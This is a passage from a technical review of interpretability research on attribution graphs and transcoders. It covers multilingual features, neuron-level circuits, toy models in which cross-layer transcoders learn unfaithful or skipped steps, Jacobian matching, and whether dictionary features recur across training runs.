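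The first two swaps show that the groups have the same function across the three languages, as well as being active in all of them, because features taken from an English prompt had the same effect in the French and Chinese ones. In the first swap, the features for "large" also weakened, as expected from the graph. But the synonym features were set to six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed only once they reached about four times that activation. It is therefore uncertain whether the model would respond to them in the same way at normal strength.

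The paths overlap less than the features do. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

The swaps show that the model combines "antonym" and "small" to give "large", but the attribution graph also leaves out how it does this. The antonym features appear to work here by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the graphs can't show this because they treat attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

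A feature's role can be hard to infer from its direction. The antonym and synonym features do opposite jobs, yet every pair of their encoder vectors has a positive dot product, and their decoder vectors are at most slightly opposed.

### A shared space in the middle layers

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how often languages share features. For paragraphs on many topics and their translations, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. English still has a special position, because features such as "say large" tend to have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

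That could mean that the shared features are really English ones that other languages borrow. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with between 20% and 90% of the text in English, and then trained a CLT on each. For every feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

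H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of the feature's active texts that are in a given language, and the sum covers all five. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is 0 for a feature that is active in one language only and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all. A feature split evenly between two languages scores about 0.43.

Average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and in a model trained on equal parts of the other four languages with no English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without English. Harrasse and colleagues call it an architectural property, but their four-layer models didn't show the pattern, so it seems to need a certain depth. The score measures only when features are active,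 so the swaps in Haiku are more direct evidence that features have the same function in each language.

The study also shows that splitting words into pieces delays abstract features. Although the researchers had trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, it still split many Arabic words into small fragments. Much of the computation in the layers up to the third then went into reassembling words. When a word stayed whole, the first layer could sometimes already link it to its equivalents in other languages.

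In the last layers, a few features turn the shared content back into a particular language. Some are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues traced the inputs of these late features to early features and token embeddings. They then set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another. Words in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking, but getting the exact word usually required further changes or a search for the right intervention strength.

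### How far the graphs reach

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, since it depends on what they found satisfying. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

A graph for one text can suggest a rule that fails on others. Goodfire returned to the task of choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, using the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found for this task use a cutoff that moves with the starting year. The CLT feature with the largest attribution to "18" instead promotes years above 12 whatever the starting year is, so it would support the wrong answer "62" after 1790. Another feature is active only for starting years from 06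 to 14. Both features look like "greater than" in this graph because the researchers selected them using a text that starts in 1711. Goodfire's results also suggest that a CLT may divide up a computation differently from the model's neurons.

Each graph explains one token, but steering can reveal effects on a longer stretch of text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended in the chosen word. The model often restructured the whole line to end in that word. This is closer to an aim than anything in the Dallas case, although it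 lasts for only one line, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Tracing among the model's own neurons

A learned dictionary only approximates the model and may compute its results by different steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by tracing paths among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than learned features, partly because they used the values in the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead use the neurons' activations, measured just after the activation function, and need about a hundredth as many units.

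They score neurons with RelP, a version of input times gradient that another group developed at the same time. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one computes

neuron = σ(g · x) × (g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are two rows of learned weights and σ is a function with values between 0 and 1. RelP measures σ on the text and treats it as a constant, along with the attention shares and the normalisation. A product of two weighted sums remains, and ordinary input times gradient counts a product twice. If the sums are 2 and 3, the product is 6. The slope with respect to the first sum is 3, so that sum gets 2 × 3 = 6, and the second gets 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both, so that each gets 3 and the total is right.

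The equal split is a convention, and the links hold for one text only, since σ and the two sums change with the text.

The main test concerns subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers used four sentence types, with 300 pairs of singular and plural examples per type to choose the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb form, and calculated

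faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)

"With the circuit" means that every neuron outside the chosen set is fixed at its average, and "with nothing" means that all neurons are. A perfect circuit scores 1, and fixing the circuit's own neurons instead should bring the score to 0. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both scores, which is roughly as few units as a sparse autoencoder needs. RelP finds these neurons with one backward pass, while the usual alternative took ten.

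The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness. These links were also tested only indirectly. A neuron drops out of the circuit when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing links, and the test then fixes that neuron at its average value. This gives little evidence about whether any particular link is real.

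### The Texas circuit in Llama

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons. From these, the researchers selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into the groups known from Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
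| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

The descriptions suggest that the model moves from representing wording to representing meaning over a few layers. In the "state" group, a neuron in layer 0 responds to the English word, one in layer 2 responds in several languages, and one in layer 4 covers a broader range of meanings. The "Dallas" label is less accurate, because one of its two neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Part of the step from city to state may therefore already be complete by layer 5.

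The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 to some value between zero and twice its normal activation was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state.

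The researchers found the same groups in another company's model without using a learned dictionary, so the groups are probably not artifacts of the CLT. But they knew which groups to look for and chose 23 of 257 neurons to match, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent discovery.

The antonym finding replicated less completely in Llama. Across nine languages and six words, Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons tied to a language and dozens tied to a word's meaning or to a dimension such as temperature. The neurons for meaning were in early and middle layers, and those for dimensions were only in middle layers. No single neuron represented "antonym" in general. Llama may spread the concept over many neurons, which a learned dictionary can combine into a few features, or it may handle antonyms differently from Haiku.

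### Does the feature follow its inputs?

If steering a feature changes the answer, the feature affects the output, but it may not have the inputs that a graph assigns to it. Arora and colleagues steered groups of neurons but measured only the model's answers, so their experiments don't show that the Texas neurons depend on the Dallas ones. Similarly, when Harrasse and colleagues changed late language features, their results didn't show which inputs those features depend on.

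Lindsey and colleagues measured the intermediate features. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the method guarantees some or all of that effect, depending on the layers involved. The Oakland prompt adds evidence because changing the city in the text activated California features in the original model. This shows that the state features depend on the city, but it doesn't show by which route, since changing a word alters many signals at once.

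The addition experiments of Ameisen and colleagues come closest to testing a feature that combines two inputs. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses a single feature for a final 6 combined with a final 9, and this feature activates features for sums that end in 5. Inhibiting the final-digit features of either number suppressed the combined feature, as an AND requires, and then the features for the sum. Features for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The suppression of the combined feature is nearly automatic because the final-digit features feed directly into it, but the changes in the model's answer are not. With the 6 inhibited, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as though it had added final digits of 9 and 9. With the 9 inhibited, it answered 91, although final digits of 6 and 6 would give 92. The experiment supports the path from digits to sum, but the graph doesn't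 predict the exact answer.

The combined feature also affects predictions outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of references, Haiku had to complete the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995, and the same feature for 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

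Two broader tests indicate how reliable traced links are in the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and compared its effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, though the near-automatic direct links probably raise this figure. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers the changes diverged, more in size than in direction. A link between neighbouring layers therefore has much better support than a path through most of the model.

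## Evidence from toy models whose true computation is known

In a real language model, researchers don't know the true steps that produce a feature. If tracing and ablation disagree about whether an input matters, either could be misleading. Even if they agree, the model may work in another way that gives the same result. Some researchers build small networks whose steps they already know, train a transcoder on them, and check whether it finds those steps.

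### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. This takes two ReLU neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If x₁ is 0.7, the first neuron gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. If x₁ is −0.7, the outputs are swapped. The inputs never interact, so a correct trace of y₁ leads only to x₁. A transcoder trained on data in which each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1 learned almost exactly these neurons.

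Olah then changed the data but not the network. In one run, 5% of the examples were the same point p, which has a 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that adds the following to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and writes p. On the repeated point, p·x is 3, so with λ = 1 and b = 2 the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. On most other points, the first three inputs add up to less than 2, so the feature is inactive. The ordinary features for those three inputs also shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

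The original network treats p like any other point, so the memorising feature is incorrect. It would be correct if the network had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts. The sparsity penalty caused the feature to form, because the true solution needs three active features on p, while the memorising feature is just as accurate on its own. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty, so it requires both repetition and a penalty.

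The new feature makes the attributions wrong. Its value before the threshold is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, so a trace of y₁ gives each of the three inputs an attribution of 1, although x₂ and x₃ have no effect on y₁ in the original. The two networks have identical outputs on p, but when x₁ drops to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the memorising feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The "Kuala Lumpur" example was a thought experiment about this kind of error, which occurred here in a trained transcoder.

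### Matching the slopes

The Jacobian shows the error without any change to the input. These are the slopes on p, again with λ = 1:

| Output | Original: slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorising feature: slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss:

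‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Comparing Jacobians makes more sense than comparing weights because different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, leaves both the function and the Jacobian unchanged.

The full matrix would be very expensive to calculate, since a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million slopes for every token. Olah avoids this by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results:

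‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this quantity over many random vectors equals the full penalty. In the example, if each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the result is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals the full penalty. Backpropagation can calculate these products efficiently, without building either matrix.

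In the toy network, this penalty removed the memorising feature. The ordinary features for the three repeated inputs were still slightly off.

A transcoder can also lower the penalty without learning the right steps. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 100. Training can use such barely active features to adjust the Jacobian while adding little to the output or to a penalty on total activity. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helps significantly, because it penalises a weakly active feature nearly as much as a strong one. Another option is to penalise each feature's own contribution to the Jacobian.

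Even without this loophole, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable for a model in superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, so the layer also becomes slightly sensitive to those other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones from side effects. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would reproduce the side effects it should remove.

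Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured such spreading in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on any token. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. When a neuron in the original layer was active, about 20 of the imitation's neurons accounted for 80% of its average response. Each neuron in the imitation drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons. One neuron in the imitation combined words for body parts with expressions of time, among other things.

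### Known neurons in a small language model

The same model can be used to test transcoders on real text. Its neurons are much easier to label than those of an ordinary model. One neuron, for example, responds to the moral at the end of a story. When an automatic grader used a neuron's description to predict where the neuron would be active, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

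Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit of 8 active at a time. It could therefore have copied the layer exactly. They looked for the closest match to each true neuron and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Active features allowed | Similarity of input directions | Similarity of output directions | Output error |
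|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 2.4% |
| 8 (the true number) | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.9% |
| 16 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.7% |

The closest of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output scored only 0.46 for the output directions, so transcoders recovered much more of the true structure. But transcoders could reach an error below 1% without finding the right neurons. The match was also worse for the input directions, which researchers use to trace where a feature comes from. Allowing fewer active features made it worse still, as one would expect if sparsity pressure pulls transcoders away from the true solution.

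These averages may exaggerate the problem because they count rarely used neurons as much as common ones, and because two input directions can differ yet respond similarly to the vectors that actually occur. The test also provides little evidence about features such as "plays basketball", because the stories are simple and the model, as Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge, is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

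### A circuit without its middle step

Olah expected an ordinary transcoder's errors to be limited because it has to give the right output after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after each step are probably using the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained because its features can also write to later layers.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what this freedom leads to. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

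(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it is the other way round, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

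i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. Neuron i therefore depends on the original inputs only through the intermediate results.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. In the per-layer version, the layer 1 feature read only e, f, g and h, as it should. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 and computed everything with eight features in layer 0. Four of these each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four handled cases where an XOR was false.

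An attribution graph from this CLT would link a, b, c and d directly to the answer. It would show e, f, g and h as by-products, although the network can't compute the answer without them. Cutting the connection between the two layers broke the network, which confirmed this dependence.

The final answer can be computed in one step with a four-entry lookup table, though this network doesn't compute it that way. One entry is the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the remaining true cases.

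### Why skipping a step is cheap

Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an already active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty for a feature is its activation multiplied by the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, so the penalty is twice the activation. Four separate features with the same activation, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total penalty of four times that activation. A Top-k rule has no such penalty, so it does not discourage a feature from writing to more layers.

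A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, and in the XOR model the CLT needed eight features for five neurons. This doesn't push the CLT toward the true steps, because the penalty depends on how many features are active on each input, not on how many the dictionary contains. A large lookup table therefore incurs little penalty as long as few entries are active at once.

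The same incentive produced Olah's memorising feature, which added a dependence that doesn't exist in the absolute value network. Here, the incentive removes a real step of the computation.

### Signs of skipping in real models

If the argument applies to language models, CLTs should rely heavily on early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and matched settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features across layers.

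They also compared two existing sets of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts and ordinary sentences. For each prompt, they added up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction, layer by layer. The total grew roughly evenly with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 when they used the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

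Neither result proves that the CLTs skip real steps, because a CLT that correctly merged a chain of amplifying features, like the Copenhagen ones, would also shift activity to early layers. The Gemma comparison is also less controlled than the GPT-2 one because its two sets came from different groups.

The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They fixed the total number of active features at 360 per token, and the split among layers was learned during training. Layer 16 had the most active features, at 14.4 per token, and was in the part of the model that was hardest to reconstruct. An older training method gave a peak in the same layer, so the peak at layer 0 in GPT-2 small is not a general rule.

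The Qwen results still partly fit the cost argument. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features although its output was easy to reconstruct. The last layers had very few, down to 0.9 in the final one, because features from earlier layers supplied part of their outputs. In preliminary results from two smaller models, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that features that rely more on writing to later layers tend to be less similar to any neuron in the original model.

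### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the words before "sell", Gemma 2 2B predicts it with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model had only memorised the wording or was also using its general knowledge of grammar, and got opposite answers from the two kinds of transcoder.

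In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling", and takes its input from features for software licences and for the phrase "and/or". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. A few direct connections from words in the licence could be the memorised part, which would make memorisation a small correction to general grammar.

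The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell", and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. These features connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph has no counterpart to the present-tense group. According to this graph, the model looks up a memorised text.

The present-tense features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying their activity by −0.7 made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same change led to words like "publishing" and "printing".

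This is good evidence that the features detect something general and can affect the form of a verb, including in the memorised text, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to complete the licence. The features write in a direction that makes present-tense verbs more likely, so reversing them could change the verb form regardless of how the model arrived at "sell". Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right here and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

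Olah's result is another reason not to treat the per-layer graph as ground truth. When data is repeated, as a widely copied licence is, a transcoder may memorise something that the model computes in a more general way. If that happened here, grammar would play a larger role in the model than it does in either graph.

### Does the skipped step matter?

The XOR model has only 16 possible inputs, few enough to list. Forty true-or-false inputs would have more than a trillion combinations, making a complete lookup table impossible, so a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. However, a transcoder doesn't need a complete table to achieve a low training loss. It could use shortcuts for common texts and leave the rest as reconstruction error.

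Critics also questioned whether the toy CLT's error matters, since its outputs are perfect. One asked for inputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1, on which its answer would differ from the original's. Such inputs are easy to find for the four-entry lookup table. One example is a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. In the original, e is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so i is 1. In the lookup table, the two closest features both compute 2 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 0, so the answer is 0, and a researcher who trusted the table would predict the wrong output.

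Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both give the correct answer for any pair of numbers, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The critic answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

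Comparing predictions about interventions avoids part of this disagreement. Setting e to zero in the original model changes the answer whenever a is true, b is false and the other XOR is true. According to the CLT's graph, it should change nothing, because the answer comes directly from the inputs. The graph is therefore wrong about the effect of this intervention, even on the 16 familiar inputs. Such errors matter to anyone who wants to stop a model's behaviour by removing an intermediate feature, or to find out whether a goal is among the model's intermediate steps.

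Lange and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for real models. Cutting the connection between layers should leave the behaviour largely intact if the layers merely strengthen one feature, but break it if a later layer depends on what an earlier one computed. A single connection is easy to cut in the XOR model because every quantity has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, features overlap, so a cut would probably disturb other computations too.

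### Proposed fixes

The most direct remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 2. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising near-term experiment but had not tried it. Another researcher tried it on Qwen 3 models and found that it made training harder to tune and had little effect on how active features were distributed over the layers. This report was informal, but it suggests that the geometry of the penalty may not be the main cause.

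A second proposal would let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per feature would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would not prevent skipping within those five layers, so a CLT with this limit could still have learned the lookup table for the XOR model.

Researchers could also force active features to be spread more evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues tested a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than the flexible version's, with 27.6% of the variance unexplained instead of 27.1%. Its replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through a graph to the input tokens without passing through error nodes, was 0.577 instead of 0.617. Zhuo and colleagues did not test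 whether the steps were more faithful. Requiring the same number of features in every layer could also do harm if it makes a transcoder learn spurious features for a layer that contributes little.

Going back to per-layer transcoders would rule out skipping between layers. However, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, reports that CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher. But this score can't detect a skipped step. The CLT for the XOR model skips one and still reconstructs everything exactly, so its graph would contain no errors and get a perfect score.

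Per-layer transcoders can also turn a general method into a lookup table. The review gives the example of addition. Other research suggests that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits, such as the feature for 6 and 9 in Haiku. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, try to avoid this by replacing the features with small matrices, only a few of which are active on each token. One matrix can transform many inputs by the same rule, so the method doesn't need a separate feature for each case. In early tests, these mixtures matched the original layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did, but they are harder to read because a matrix has no single output direction to label.

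## Evidence from checks against the original layer and repeated training

Researchers don't know the true steps a real language model takes, so they can check a transcoder against the MLP it replaces, whose neurons and weights are all open to inspection. They can also retrain the transcoder from a different random start to see whether the same features return. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 openly available transcoders with the original neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained more transcoders to test repeatability. Many features were near copies of single neurons, and these copies passed the checks far better than the other features. This is a problem for tracing how a model combines words, because the copies are scarce in the early layers, where much of the combining seems to happen.

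### The two input directions of a gated neuron

A ReLU neuron has one input direction, its row of W_in, which a researcher can compare directly with a feature's encoder vector. The neurons in these models are gated, so each has two rows, g and u. When such a neuron is strongly active, g · x is nearly always large and positive. The function σ is then close to 1, and the neuron is close to the product (g · x) × (u · x). The slope of this product with respect to x is

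(u · x) · g + (g · x) · u

If both dot products are 3, the slope is 3(g + u), but if u · x is −3 instead, the slope is 3(u − g). The sign of u · x determines which of two directions matters, and both signs are about equally common. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the sum and the difference of the two rows the neuron's effective encoders. They treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, that write in opposite directions. The bilinear AND gate produced the same pair of directions.

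This works best when the two dot products are similar in size. With g · x = 9 and u · x = 1, the slope would be g + 9u, which points in nearly the same direction as u. For 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same neuron. A match usually means a cosine similarity above 0.7, though some of the counts use 0.6. In most of the transcoders, these features form a visibly distinct cluster, so the category isn't just a product of the cutoff.

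A feature whose decoder matches a neuron can still respond to different inputs, so it matters that the encoder matches too. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron and measured how well the neuron's activity predicted when the feature was active, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The median was 0.22 for features with an encoder similarity between 0.3 and 0.5, but at least 0.96 for those above 0.7.

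Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for much of its activity. These are the figures for Gemma 3, about two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second column rises partly because larger models have more neurons, while all four transcoders have about 262,000 features. The third column is much higher because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. Neuron features are still more selective than the neurons they match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its matching neuron.

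### Comparing Jacobians

Each active transcoder feature adds one matrix, the product of its decoder and encoder vectors, to the transcoder's Jacobian. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this Jacobian and the MLP's, with each matrix flattened into a single vector. In Olah's toy network, the memorising feature's Jacobian was a 3 × 3 matrix of 1s, while the original layer's had 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so their alignment would be 3 / (√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58.

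For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Five more transcoders for Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern in late layers, with the other features scoring around 0.1.

No sparse substitute can score 1. A transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, while the layer's own Jacobian is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. But sparsity explains only part of the shortfall. When Shabalin and Piotrowski limited the MLP to as many of its own neurons as the transcoder had active features, it scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers.

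Olah warns that an ideal transcoder shouldn't match the side effects in a layer's Jacobian, but this is a weak defense of the features that match no neuron. Even on Olah's account, a real feature should match its one strong direction, and at 0.05 these features barely do.

The test covers only very small changes to the input, a narrower scope than the word "faithful" suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions. A feature could correctly describe what happens when one word replaces another and still get the local slopes wrong. Ordinary training doesn't reward matching slopes, which is why Olah proposed adding them to the loss.

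### Training twice

If a feature belongs to the model, retraining a dictionary from a different random start should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

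For an MLP in Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of 131,000 features. Even among nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Runs of top-k autoencoders overlapped less than runs of autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty on activity.

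The features that didn't recur were often easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in the other run was an unrelated feature for word fragments. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but doubt that it is a complete list of what the model uses.

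Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with Top-k transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Size of dictionary | Features that recur | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

At the second-largest dictionary size, 89% of the neuron features recurred, compared with only about 3% of the others. Making the dictionary 32 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features, to 22,000. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 counting each neuron once per sign.

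The result was different for a JumpReLU transcoder, in which each feature has its own learned cutoff. One with about 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features matched no neuron. The close link between recurring features and neurons therefore depends on how researchers train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the unmatched features.

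A feature that fails to recur may also be less arbitrary than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of returning, but this isn't comparable with the 42% figure because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder vectors. The unstable features were rarer, and removing them harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

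The unstable features were also more closely tied to spelling. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% and 32%, respectively. As a group, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the model's activity as those from another, so each run may be dividing a shared region differently. Two runs could then disagree about which of several features supplied an input but agree on how much the group supplied. Neither study tested this for traced inputs.

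Recurrence across training runs doesn't rule out a mistake either. The incentive that produced Olah's memorising feature would be present in every run, so it could produce the same mistake each time.

### Features that stay where they started

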